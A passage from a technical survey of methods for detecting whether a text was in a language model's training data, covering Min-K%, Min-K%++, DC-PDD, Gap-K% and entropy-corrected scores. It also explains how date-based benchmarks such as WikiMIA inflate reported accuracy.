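The same paper proves that the best statistic for both tasks is the text's probability under the model divided by its probability in human writing generally. Reference models and neighbours are then two ways of estimating the denominator. However, the proof for membership assumes a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training set perfectly. Such a model gives zero probability to any text outside that set, which makes membership trivial to detect. The theorem therefore offers little guidance about a model trained for a single pass over its data.

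The experiments ranked 15 methods on detecting training data (membership), using five Pythia models, and on detecting text generated by three open models. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order, and it rose to 0.78 among the ten methods that did best on membership. Binoculars, a detector of machine-generated text, had the highest average AUC on both tasks. It divides a text's loss by the loss that one model's predictions would typically have under a second, similar model.

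zlib transferred badly, falling from tenth place on membership to fourteenth on machine-written text. Such text is easier to compress than human writing as well as easier to predict, so dividing the loss by the compressed size cancels much of the difference.

DetectGPT and the neighbourhood attack have identical results throughout because the experiments used the same formula and the same altered copies for both, with T5 replacing 30% of the words. Mattern and colleagues got their best results by replacing a single word, so this comparison doesn't test their attack in its original form.

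### The cost in model queries

Scoring one text with 100 neighbours takes 101 passes through the target model, while the plain loss takes one. Generating the neighbours also takes one BERT pass for every word that might be replaced, though BERT is much smaller than most targets. Ilić and colleagues report that SPV-MIA, a rival attack that compares paraphrases under the target and a specially trained reference model, takes about 42 passes, and that their own method takes two.

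Using fewer neighbours can save only a limited amount of computation before accuracy drops. On news, 50 neighbours worked nearly as well as 100, but accuracy fell quickly below 50. Mitchell and colleagues likewise found that their detector kept improving up to about 100 copies.

*Noisy Neighbors* (2024) creates altered copies by adding random noise to the embeddings inside the target model, so it doesn't need the word-swapping model. Its results were close to those of shadow models with less computation, but the tester has to choose the amount of noise and needs access to the target model's internals.

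*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) compares each token with alternatives in the same position, keeping the preceding text unchanged, instead of rescoring whole copies. If the target model supplies both the alternatives and the scores, one pass is enough, because the model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The tester then needs all of these probabilities, whereas the neighbourhood attack needs only those of the tokens in each text it scores.

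## Min-K% probability and later scores built from single tokens

The neighbourhood attack takes about a hundred passes through the target model to score one text. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed Min-K% Prob, a signal that takes one pass and uses no second model. It averages only the lowest token log-probabilities in the text.

### Averaging the least likely tokens

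The calculation starts from the same token probabilities as the loss:

1. Record the log-probability of every token in the text.
2. Keep the $k$% of tokens with the lowest values.
3. Average those values. A high average, meaning one close to zero, suggests that the text is a member.

In symbols, the score is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{t \in M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $M$ is the set of positions kept in step 2 and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses the sign, so a low value there suggests a member. It also adds up the values instead of averaging them, which would make long texts look like non-members.

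Shi and colleagues based the method on the hypothesis that an unseen text tends to contain a few outlier words, to which the model gives very low probability, and that a text from the training data is less likely to contain them. They tried values of $k$ from 10 to 50 on a validation set with a large LLaMA model, found that 20 worked best and used it in all their experiments. It is still the usual choice, and *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, also uses it. Setting $k$ to 100 gives the loss with its sign reversed.

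Texts A and B from the first section have ten tokens each, so a $k$ of 20 keeps two.

| | Text A (member) | Text B (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Two lowest log-probabilities | −4.0 and −3.0 | −4.2 and −3.4 |
| Min-K% score | −3.5 | −3.8 |

A now has the higher score, so the ranking is right even though A's loss is higher. The eight easy tokens that gave B its low loss no longer count. But the result depends on $k$. At 30%, B's third-lowest token adds only −0.05, the scores become −3.1 for A and −2.6 for B, and the tester picks the wrong text again.

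The correct ranking also doesn't show that training put A ahead. In the earlier examples, training lowered A's loss by 0.1 nats per token, or 1 nat over its ten tokens. If training spread that reduction evenly, A's two hardest tokens would have averaged −3.6 without it, and A would have ranked above B anyway. If the whole reduction came from those two tokens, they would have averaged −4.0 without training, and training would have moved A above B.

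There is some reason to expect hard tokens to benefit more from training. *Gap-K%* derives that one training step pushes on the correct token in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push is about 20 times as strong for a token with a probability of 0.02 as for one with a probability of 0.95. An easy token's loss is also already close to zero and can't fall much further. However, the log-probabilities of the hardest tokens vary more from text to text. Min-K% improves on the loss only if discarding the easy tokens increases the effect of training by more than it increases this variation.

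### Unseen text made of common words

Min-K% does not adjust for how rare or common the least likely words are. Suppose an unseen diary entry about a day at the beach uses only everyday words, and its two least likely tokens have log-probabilities of −2.2 and −1.8. It scores −2.0, above text A's −3.5, so the tester mistakes it for a member. The diary scores 1.5 higher because of its plain vocabulary, and this difference is larger than the 0.5 that training can have added, at most, to A's score.

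Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the same failure in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*. Their unseen text, which uses words such as "boys" and "great", scores −0.88, higher than the −2.94 for their training text, which uses words such as "erudite" and "conundrum".

Min-K% also fails on long repetitive texts. Text B scored badly because two of its ten tokens were hard to predict. If repetition extended B to 100 tokens, and the other 98 each had a log-probability of −0.05, only two of the lowest 20 would be hard to predict. The score would rise from −3.8 to about −0.4, and B would again look like a member. Min-K% therefore corrects for easy tokens only when they make up less than about 80% of the text.

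### The WikiMIA benchmark

Shi and colleagues wanted to test models whose developers hadn't published their training data. They built a benchmark, WikiMIA, from the dates of Wikipedia pages:

1. For non-members, they collected pages about events that Wikipedia's editors had created since the start of 2023, after the models' training.
2. For members, they took pages about events from before 2017, because many developers train on copies of Wikipedia.
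3. They removed pages with little prose, such as timelines and lists. This left 394 new pages, and they chose 394 old ones at random to match.
4. They cut the texts to 32, 64, 128 or 256 words and had ChatGPT paraphrase them for a second version of the test.

They used only events because a new page about a historical figure could repeat text the model had already seen. The dates make it nearly certain that the new pages are non-members, but they also give the two groups different subject matter, a flaw the next section covers. Few pages are long enough for the longest cut. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues count 776 texts of 32 words, 542 of 64, 250 of 128 and 82 of 256.

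The table gives averages over five models with between 2.8 and 66 billion parameters, each tested on original and paraphrased text.

| Signal | Mean AUC | Members caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | 0.72 | 22.2% |
| Perplexity | 0.67 | 19.3% |
| Smaller reference model | 0.66 | 13.2% |
| zlib | 0.65 | 20.6% |
| Neighbours | 0.65 | 17.2% |
| Lowercasing | 0.61 | 10.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a 7.4% improvement over perplexity, which is the relative increase from 0.67 to 0.72. The absolute difference is 0.05. At a 5% false positive rate, Min-K%'s lead over zlib is less than two percentage points. On the smallest model, Pythia-2.8B, zlib detected more members than Min-K% did.

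Paraphrasing lowered the AUC of Min-K% by at most 0.02 on any model, while it lowered the AUC of zlib by 0.06 to 0.11. A paraphrase keeps the facts but changes the wording, so a score whose AUC barely falls can't depend much on the model having memorised exact sentences.

Shi and colleagues also found that AUC rose with text length and with model size, from LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version to its 65-billion-parameter one. They suggest that larger models memorise more and longer texts contain more memorised information. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, later found less regular trends. On texts of 128 words, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.715 with 13 billion parameters, 0.739 with 30 billion and 0.736 with 65 billion. Averaged over five models, its AUC was 0.678 on texts of 32 words, 0.663 on 64 words and 0.710 on 128 words.

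### Books, benchmark questions and unlearning

Shi and colleagues next applied Min-K% to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, to look for copyrighted books. The known members were 50 books that ChatGPT had memorised, according to earlier research, and the non-members were 50 books first published in 2023. They drew 100 excerpts of 512 words from each book. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.88, against 0.84 for perplexity, 0.81 for zlib and 0.75 for neighbours.

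Shi and colleagues then chose the threshold that classified those excerpts most accurately and applied it to 100 books from Books3, a collection of copyrighted books in the Pile. For nearly 90% of the books, the threshold flagged more than half of each book's excerpts as members. They call this strong evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on copyrighted books.

The evidence is weaker than the AUC implies. The known members and non-members differed in publication date, as in WikiMIA. The members were also books that ChatGPT had already been shown to have memorized, which makes them easier to detect than an obscure novel. Most importantly, the test included no older books known to be absent from GPT-3's training data, so nobody can say how many excerpts from an unseen book published in 1990 or 2010 the threshold would have flagged.

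The result also didn't hold for another version of GPT-3. OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-003 by the time Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran their tests, so they used davinci-002 with BookMIA, a set of 9,870 book excerpts from Shi and colleagues. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.639, almost the same as perplexity's 0.635.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the method itself. Shi and colleagues inserted 200 examples from each of several question-answering and text-classification benchmarks into ordinary web text and trained LLaMA 7B on the mixture for one pass. They kept another 200 examples from each benchmark as non-members, so members and non-members came from the same source. Across four benchmarks, Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.86 and perplexity 0.84, a lead of 0.02, which is less than half the lead on WikiMIA.

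These AUCs are high because the training conditions favoured memorisation. The whole mixture had only 27 million tokens, and the learning rate was a constant $10^{-4}$. At $10^{-5}$, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.64 on BoolQ and from 0.74 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Repetition again made examples easier to detect.

The amount of surrounding training text had opposite effects on different material. Adding more web text made the benchmark questions easier to detect, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the model memorises unusual items better when they stand out more. When they instead mixed news articles with other news articles, a larger training set made detection harder, as theory predicts. Most documents in a real training corpus resemble many others, so the news result probably applies better to them.

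Shi and colleagues also used Min-K% to audit unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces certain material. They used the score to find passages the model might still remember, then looked for evidence in the text it generated. They compared LLaMA 2 7B with a version that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Of about 1,000 passages from the first four books, 188 had nearly the same score under both models. Given the openings of those passages, the altered model continued ten of them in ways that GPT-4 rated as close to the original story. In a similar test with questions about the books, the altered model's answers shared more words with the reference answers for questions selected using Min-K% (an overlap of 0.23) than for the other questions (0.10).

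### Min-K%++ and the rest of the vocabulary

Of all the probabilities that a model computes at each position, Min-K% uses only the one for the actual token. A log-probability of −1.6 means something different when the model had no clear favourite than when it strongly expected another word. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, who first posted their method in April 2024, therefore standardise each log-probability:

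$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's predicted distribution. The Min-K%++ score is the average of the lowest $k$% of the $z_t$ values, and a high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

The next table shows the calculation of $z$ for one word in two contexts. The word has a probability of 0.20 in both, so Min-K% treats the two cases alike.

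| | Open context | Confident context |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the other candidates | eight at 0.10 | one at 0.70, one at 0.10 |
| Log-probability of the actual word | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Mean $\mu$ | −2.16 | −0.80 |
| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Standardised value $z$ | +2.0 | −1.1 |

The actual word was the model's most probable prediction in the open context, but in the confident context the model gave a different word a high probability. Zhang, Sun and colleagues treat the second case as a sign that the model wasn't trained on this text.

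The theoretical argument for Min-K%++ resembles the one behind DetectGPT. It holds that training places examples at or near local peaks of the model's probability function. The argument applies to continuous data, and the paper checks it by altering single pixels in the training images of an image generator. Words don't vary continuously, so for text the method tests whether the actual token is more probable than its alternatives. Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison.

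Standardising corrects for the model's uncertainty in each context, not for the text's difficulty. If the model's first choice is just the sensible word, an unseen text gets the same high $z$ as a training text. Standardising can also make training data harder to detect. When one word has probability $p$ and the remaining candidates share the rest equally, the formula for the top word reduces to $z = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. If training raised that word's probability from 0.20 to 0.90, its $z$ would fall from 2.0 to 0.33, although the model now predicts it far better. This has a limited effect on the score, which uses only the lowest values, and those mostly belong to words the model didn't favour.

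A single typing error can dominate a Min-K%++ score much more easily than a Min-K% score, because $z$ falls much faster than the log-probability as the model gives a different token a probability closer to 1. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and the text contains the only alternative, $z$ is about −32. If the probability is 0.9999, $z$ is about −100, but the log-probability of the token in the text only falls from −6.9 to −9.2.

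Min-K%++ needs the full next-token distribution at every position, but no extra passes through the model. An interface that returns only the probabilities of the actual tokens is enough for Min-K% but not for Min-K%++, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't test Min-K%++ on GPT-3.

On WikiMIA, Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that Min-K%++ improves average AUC over Min-K% by 10.5 percentage points for 32-word texts, 12.3 for 64-word texts and 6.2 for 128-word texts. Three of the five models tested are LLaMA models, on which the improvement was between 6 and 20 points, compared with between 1 and 7 on the other two. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* tests five models outside the LLaMA family and reports average AUCs of 0.677 for Min-K%++ and 0.676 for Min-K%. Most of the gain reported by Zhang, Sun and colleagues is therefore specific to LLaMA.

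For LLaMA-13B, each part of the correction raised the AUC. It was 0.680 with the plain log-probability, 0.773 after only subtracting the mean, 0.750 after only dividing by the standard deviation, and 0.848 after doing both.

Gains were also smaller on MIMIR, Duan and colleagues' benchmark of texts from the Pile. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, Min-K%++ averaged 0.587 and Min-K% 0.559. Min-K%++ did slightly worse than Min-K% on the 160-million-parameter version. It also fell behind Min-K% on more closely matched data, which a later section covers.

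### Word frequency as a correction

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tackle the problem of common words directly. Their method, DC-PDD, compares the model's probability for each token with the token's frequency in a large public corpus:

$$\alpha_t = -p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \, \log f(x_t)$$

Here $f(x_t)$ is the token's share of the corpus. A rare token that the model predicts confidently gets a higher value than a common token predicted with the same confidence. DC-PDD caps each value at $a$ so that a few tokens can't dominate the score. It then averages the values over the first occurrence of each token, because a model easily predicts tokens that have already appeared in the text. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

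DC-PDD would give the word the same value in both contexts above, because it ignores the other candidates. If the word's probability is 0.20, the value is 0.9 when the word makes up 1% of the corpus and 2.8 when it makes up one millionth.

The correction is weak compared with the differences it has to offset. Making a word 10,000 times rarer only triples the value. Suppose an unseen text contains a one-in-a-thousand word with a probability of 0.40, and a member text contains a one-in-a-million word with a probability of 0.05. The values are 2.8 and 0.7, so the more common word still looks more like training data.

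The limit $a$ changes the method further. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.01, at which a one-in-a-million word reaches the maximum once its probability exceeds about 0.0007. For a word that makes up 1% of the corpus, the threshold is about 0.002. Nearly every token then gets the same value, and the score mostly measures how many tokens the model assigned extremely low probability. The method in effect returns to the outlier hypothesis behind Min-K%, but counts the outliers instead of averaging them. This would also explain why the choice of corpus hardly mattered. With Pythia on WikiMIA, a gigabyte of legal cases gave an AUC of 0.687 and ten gigabytes of general web text gave 0.698.

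DC-PDD needs only the probabilities of the actual tokens and a public corpus in the right language, so it also works with GPT-3. On BookMIA it reached an AUC of 0.725 with $a = 10$, but 0.676 with the recommended $a = 0.01$. Min-K% reached 0.639, and lowercasing, the best earlier signal, reached 0.671.

The group also built a Chinese benchmark, PatentMIA, from 5,000 patents published before 2023 and 5,000 with priority dates after March 2024. DC-PDD scored 0.699 and 0.689 on two Chinese models, compared with 0.643 and 0.637 for Min-K%. On WikiMIA, both methods averaged 0.71 over four models.

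### Distance from the top prediction, and neighbouring tokens

*Gap-K%*, from January 2026, replaces the mean in Min-K%++ with the log-probability of the model's first choice:

$$g_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \max_v \log p(v \mid x_{<t})}{\sigma_t}$$

The value is 0 when the next token in the text is the model's first choice, and negative otherwise. In the example, $g$ is 0 in the open context and −1.8 in the confident one. The method then averages $g$ over short runs of neighbouring tokens, six for LLaMA models and three for others, and takes the mean of the lowest 20% of these averages. A high score, close to zero, suggests that the text is a member. Like Min-K%++, the method needs the full next-token distribution.

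The argument for using the most probable token is that a training step pushes down hardest on the most probable wrong candidate, so training should reduce confident errors most. For a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on 64-word WikiMIA texts, the gap exceeded three standard deviations for 35.5% of tokens in members and 39.9% in non-members.

*Gap-K%* reports average gains over Min-K%++ on WikiMIA of 2.1 percentage points in AUC for 32 words and 2.6 for both 64 and 128. An experiment with the same Pythia model and 64-word texts separates the two changes:

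| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Min-K%++ | 0.726 |
| Min-K%++ with the first choice in place of the mean | 0.723 |
| Min-K%++ averaged over neighbouring tokens | 0.738 |
| Gap-K%, with both changes | 0.748 |

The gap that gives Gap-K% its name didn't improve detection by itself, but averaging scores over neighboring tokens did. Shuffling the tokens before averaging reduced the AUC to 0.729, which suggests that the signal separating training text from unseen text extends over phrases. The improvements were smaller on MIMIR, where Gap-K% with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia beat Min-K%++ by 0.7 points on Wikipedia and by 0.3 on GitHub code, web pages and medical papers.

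Arkhmammadova had already averaged over neighbouring tokens in Win-k, which applies Min-K% to windows of consecutive tokens. This was meant to reduce noise in small models, whose single-token probabilities vary widely. In one unseen news text, averaging cut the variance of the values from 10.25 to 2.24. Results on small fine-tuned models were mixed. Win-k beat Min-K% by at most about 2 points on two of the datasets, and scored 8 points below it on Wikipedia text with the largest MobileLLM model.

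The position of a token in the text may matter too. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PDR*, argue that confident predictions near the start are better evidence of memorisation, because the model has little context to help it there. They multiply each token's value by a weight that falls steadily through the text:

$$w(t) = 1 - \alpha \, \frac{t-1}{T-1}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ sets how far the weight falls. For Min-K% and Min-K%++, they choose the lowest tokens first and weight them afterwards. This requires no additional access. On WikiMIA texts of 128 words, it raised Min-K%++ from 0.838 to 0.884 with LLaMA-13B, but it lowered Min-K% from 0.695 to 0.678 with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. The opening is also where a Wikipedia page usually gives the date of an event, so part of the gain may come from the benchmark.

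### Subtracting the model's uncertainty

The free-energy paper, from September 2026, goes back to using the whole text and corrects the loss with the model's entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is before the actual token is known:

$$h_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The score, called Energy Transfer Detection or ETD, subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of the entropy from each token's loss and averages over the set $F$ of first occurrences:

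$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{t \in F} \left[-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \lambda h_t\right]$$

A low ETD score suggests a member. The default $\lambda$ is 0.5, which gives the word in the example a value of 0.53 in the open context and 1.21 in the confident one. The entropy is the Min-K%++ mean $\mu_t$ with its sign reversed, so with a $\lambda$ of 1, each term would be the numerator of the Min-K%++ formula with its sign reversed. By default, ETD subtracts only half the entropy. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation or select the lowest tokens. Like Min-K%++, it requires the full next-token distribution.

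The name comes from Helmholtz free energy in physics, which is a system's internal energy minus its temperature times its entropy. The analogy adds no evidence that the score works, but the paper also gives a statistical reason. Take a random non-member and a random member, and let $\Delta L$ and $\Delta H$ be the differences in their average loss and entropy. The variance of the corrected difference is

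$$\text{Var}(\Delta L - \lambda \Delta H) = \text{Var}(\Delta L) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(\Delta L, \Delta H) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(\Delta H)$$

Texts that are hard to predict usually have both high loss and high entropy, so their covariance is positive and a moderate $\lambda$ reduces the variance. Subtracting a reference model's loss has the same aim, but here the estimate of difficulty comes from the target model itself.

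With GPT-NeoX-20B on WikiMIA, subtracting entropy cut the variance by 53%. If the average difference between members and non-members had stayed the same, its ratio to the standard deviation would have risen by a factor of 1.46. The ratio rose by a factor of only 1.19 because the model was also less uncertain on members, so the subtraction removed roughly 18% of the average difference. Under the normal model from the section on loss, a factor of 1.19 should raise the AUC from 0.710 to about 0.745, close to the measured 0.743.

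Using only the first occurrence of each token accounted for part of the improvement. The plain loss had an AUC of 0.685 in this test. Using only first occurrences raised it to 0.710, subtracting entropy instead raised it to 0.723, and doing both raised it to 0.743.

Averaged over five models, ETD's AUC on WikiMIA was 0.696, 1.7 percentage points above the best of seven earlier signals. On StackMIAsub, a benchmark that separates old and new Stack Exchange posts by date, it was 0.628, a gain of 3.5 points. At a 5% false positive rate on WikiMIA, ETD caught 22.0% of members, compared with 18.2% for zlib, the next best signal. The paper also highlights that Min-K%++'s AUC fell by 5.1 points from 128-word to 256-word WikiMIA texts, while ETD's rose by 2.1. But there were only 41 members and 41 non-members at the longer length, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

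## Why early accuracy figures were too high: dates, wording and overlap

Most of the AUCs of 0.7 and above in the previous section come from WikiMIA, where every non-member is newer than every member. In February 2024, Duan and colleagues tested the established signals on members and non-members from the same sources and the same period, and the signals did little better than guessing. Researchers later traced most of the difference between these results and the WikiMIA results to how the non-members were chosen.

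### Near-chance results on the Pile

The Pile comes with a test set that its creators held out at random. For their benchmark, MIMIR, Duan and colleagues drew 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources within the Pile, and 10,000 of each from the Pile as a whole. To remove near-copies, they dropped any non-member for which more than 80% of its 13-word strings occurred in the training data.

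The table gives AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model whose developers had removed duplicates from its training data.

| Signal | Whole Pile | Wikipedia | Web pages | PubMed papers | Maths problems | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.506 | 0.485 | 0.678 |
| zlib | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.506 | 0.481 | 0.690 |
| Min-K% | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.495 | 0.683 |
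| Neighbours | 0.511 | 0.520 | 0.514 | 0.497 | 0.475 | 0.660 |
| Reference model | 0.558 | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.559 | 0.512 | 0.559 |

With 1,000 texts in each group, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.013, so most of the single-source figures for the first four signals, outside GitHub, are consistent with guessing. For the whole Pile, the standard error is about 0.004, so even an AUC of 0.513 is probably better than guessing, but it is far too close to 0.5 to show whether any one text was in the training data.

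Results were similar on the stricter measure, the share of members detected at a 1% false positive rate. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, no signal detected more than 1.9% of members on any source except GitHub. On the whole Pile, the loss detected 2.6% with that model and 2.2% with the 70-million-parameter model, which can have memorised very little. GitHub files probably account for most of the excess over the 1% expected by chance.

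### The GitHub exception

Duan and colleagues doubt that code is easier to detect than other text, and attribute the apparent difference to their own filter. Code contains so much repeated text, such as copyright notices, function definitions and HTML tags, that the rule against 80% overlap removed many ordinary files from the non-members. The remaining files were often untypical of GitHub, such as a file of Burmese news text from a collection of language resources. A model trained mostly on ordinary code gives such files a high loss whether or not they were in its training data.

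Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) checked this in *SoK*, a review of membership tests on language models. They used a blind baseline, a classifier that guesses membership from the text alone and never queries the model. They trained it on the word counts of 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.507 on GitHub files taken directly from the Pile's random split, but 0.679 on MIMIR's filtered GitHub files, almost exactly the AUC of the loss. For the other six sources, it stayed between 0.497 and 0.525, so the filter created no visible difference in word counts between members and non-members there.

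Even a mild filter can create a difference between the groups if it applies to only one of them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document with two copies. If both copies are in the training set, deduplication keeps one as a member. If both are in the test set, a filter that compares test documents only with training documents keeps both as non-members. Deduplicating the whole corpus before splitting it prevents this, but only the model's developer can do that.

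### Data size, repetition and the search for a reference

Duan and colleagues also examined why the signals were so weak. For each of a series of checkpoints saved during Pythia's training, they took members from the 100 most recent training steps, so that recency could not explain any change between checkpoints. The AUC began near chance, rose quickly over the next few thousand steps, and then declined for the rest of the first pass. They suggest that the model overfits while it has seen little data for its size and generalises better as it sees more. The exception was the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which stayed near chance throughout.

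In one family of 2.8-billion-parameter models, the AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes over the training data. Each model had processed 55 billion tokens, some in one pass over a large dataset and others in up to 14 passes over a smaller one. Results for a second family, SILO, were less consistent. As the number of passes increased, detection of threads from the forum Hacker News improved at first and then levelled off or fell, while detection of maths problems got worse.

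Duplicates in the training data also expose a model to the same text more than once. Duan and colleagues tested attacks on two versions of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, one trained on the original Pile, which contains duplicates, and one trained on the deduplicated Pile. On Wikipedia, the reference-model attack had an AUC of 0.639 with duplicates and 0.579 without them. The difference was smaller for the loss attack, which had an AUC of 0.535 with duplicates and 0.516 without them.

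StableLM, the reference model in these tests, performed best of eight candidates. Against the largest deduplicated Pythia on Wikipedia text, the other seven, including GPT-2, LLaMA 7B and a smaller Pythia, had AUCs between 0.510 and 0.546. The ranking varied by source, and the smaller Pythia did best on arXiv papers, with an AUC of 0.581.

One failure occurred on Hacker News with a SILO model as the reference. The AUC was 0.453, and it fell to 0.398 when the target was the 160-million-parameter Pythia. SILO's training data included Hacker News threads, probably some of those under test. Training on those threads would lower SILO's loss on the members and make them look like non-members.

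StableLM's training data also overlapped heavily with the Pile, so its advantage did not come from being unfamiliar with the members. Duan and colleagues suggest that its much larger corpus let it predict non-members about as well as Pythia did, while the largest Pythia model had overfitted some members. The advantage did not carry over to attacks on the OLMo models, where using StableLM gave AUCs of 0.510 and 0.488 on Wikipedia.

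### Unseen texts that share wording with the training data

A document can be absent from the training data even though much of its wording is present. Duan and colleagues measured this overlap by calculating the share of each non-member's sequences of seven consecutive words that also occurred in the Pile's training set. The average for Wikipedia was 32.5%, or about 63 of the 194 sequences in a 200-word text. It was 41.0% for PubMed papers, 62.3% for legal opinions, 72.8% for maths problems and 76.9% for GitHub files.

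These strings come from quotations, stock phrases, standard legal wording and other boilerplate, and reasonable deduplication of whole documents would not remove them. They weaken detection because training on other documents has already lowered the model's loss on much of a non-member that contains them. Also, a member that shares its wording with thousands of other texts adds little to what the model would have learned without it.

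To test the effect of overlap, Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members that had at most 20% of their seven-word strings in the training data. Every signal improved sharply. Meeus and colleagues later ran their word-count classifier on the same filtered sets, and the last column shows its AUC.

| Source | Loss, all non-members | Loss, low-overlap only | Reference, all non-members | Reference, low-overlap only | Word counts, low-overlap only |
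|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.580 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.644 | 0.539 |
| PubMed papers | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.783 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.715 | 0.730 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.559 | 0.615 | 0.860 |

The last column gives reason to doubt that the second column shows the signal's true strength with the blurred cases removed. The filter picked out non-members that were unlike the training data, and on PubMed and GitHub a classifier with no access to the model separated them from the members about as well as the loss did. Duan and colleagues don't recommend such filtering, because it departs from the standard membership experiment. On Wikipedia, the loss beat the word-count classifier by 0.086, but this doesn't prove memorisation, because a simple classifier can miss differences that a 12-billion-parameter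 language model picks up.

### Members with a few words changed

In the opposite test, Duan and colleagues replaced 1, 10 or 25 tokens of each member with random ones, then applied loss thresholds that flagged 1%, 5% or 10% of ordinary non-members. None of the altered members fell below any of these thresholds, so the test flagged them less often than text the model had never seen.

This is unsurprising for 25 random tokens but hard to reconcile with the arithmetic for a single one. A very unlikely token might add 20 nats to the total loss. In a text of 250 tokens, that is 0.08 nats per token, and ordinary texts differ from one another by several times that amount. A shift that small should have left many of the altered members below the 10% threshold. The single-token result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

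In a more realistic test, Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase members in a different style while keeping the details. At the loss threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary non-members, only 0.2% of the rewritten arXiv papers, none of the Wikipedia articles and 1.1% of the Hacker News threads counted as members. A tester who has only a reworded copy of a confidential memo would therefore probably get a negative result even if a company had trained on the original. Duan and colleagues argue that membership should perhaps cover texts close in meaning to a training text, since an auditor usually cares more about the information than the exact string.

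### How WikiMIA's dates give the answer away

WikiMIA's non-members all describe events from 2023 onwards. A model whose training data ended in 2022 assigns low probability to the year 2023 and to the names of people and products that became known that year, so it gives a higher loss to almost any text about 2023. An article from 2014 that the model never saw would still get a low loss and be misclassified as a member.

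A single year mentioned in a text can affect its average log-likelihood more than training on the text does. Suppose the model gives "2014" a probability of 0.10 in an old article and "2023" a probability of 0.001 in a new one. The log-probabilities differ by 4.6 nats. In a text of 40 tokens, about the length of those in WikiMIA's shortest version, that adds a difference of 0.115 nats per token, about five times the 0.0221 that Banaei and colleagues measured for inserting a text into the training data once.

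Min-K% is especially sensitive to this because it averages only the least likely tokens, which tend to include new dates and names. With $k$ at 20%, it averages eight tokens from the same text, and one surprising year can move that average by up to 0.58. Duan and colleagues' results fit this account, since Min-K% had a clear lead over the loss only when the non-members were newer articles. On Wikipedia articles from MIMIR, the AUC was 0.517 for Min-K% and 0.516 for the loss. When they replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the AUCs rose to 0.719 for Min-K% and 0.680 for the loss.

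Shi and colleagues found that paraphrasing WikiMIA's texts hardly lowered the AUC of Min-K%. The dates also explain this result, because a paraphrase keeps the year and the names.

Duan and colleagues found that a larger time gap between members and non-members makes them easier to tell apart. For arXiv papers, they kept the members fixed, all from before July 2020, and took non-members from progressively later months. The highest AUC rose from 0.723 with papers from August 2020 to 0.795 with papers from June 2023. Differences in overlap account for some of this effect. Papers in the Pile's own test set shared 39.3% of their seven-word strings with the training data, compared with 22.7% for papers from August 2020 and 20.5% for those from June 2023. The last two figures are close, so the rise in AUC between those two months probably comes from new topics, terms and dates.

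A threshold chosen on texts selected by date produces too many false positives on ordinary texts. Duan and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the new Wikipedia articles, then applied them to non-members from the Pile. The false positive rates there were 9.8% for loss, 10.3% for Min-K%, 7.9% for zlib and 7.5% for the reference model.

The threshold used to claim that GPT-3 had trained on copyrighted books was also set using non-member books published in 2023, so it may have wrongly flagged many excerpts from older books.

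### A test in which nothing was a member

The most direct evidence comes from Maini and Suri's *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, in ICLR Blogposts, which re-examines the paper that introduced DC-PDD, the signal that compares token probabilities with word frequencies. Maini and Suri kept WikiMIA's new pages but replaced its members with Wikipedia articles from the Pile's validation set. Pythia had trained on neither group, so a sound membership signal should have had an AUC of 0.5.

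With the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the AUC was 0.636 for the loss and 0.667 for DC-PDD. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had reported 0.698 for DC-PDD with a Pythia model on the original WikiMIA, so most of its apparent success remained after every member was removed. Some of the difference between the two groups of articles may come from subject matter as well as dates, because the replacement articles covered all of Wikipedia, while the new pages covered only events.

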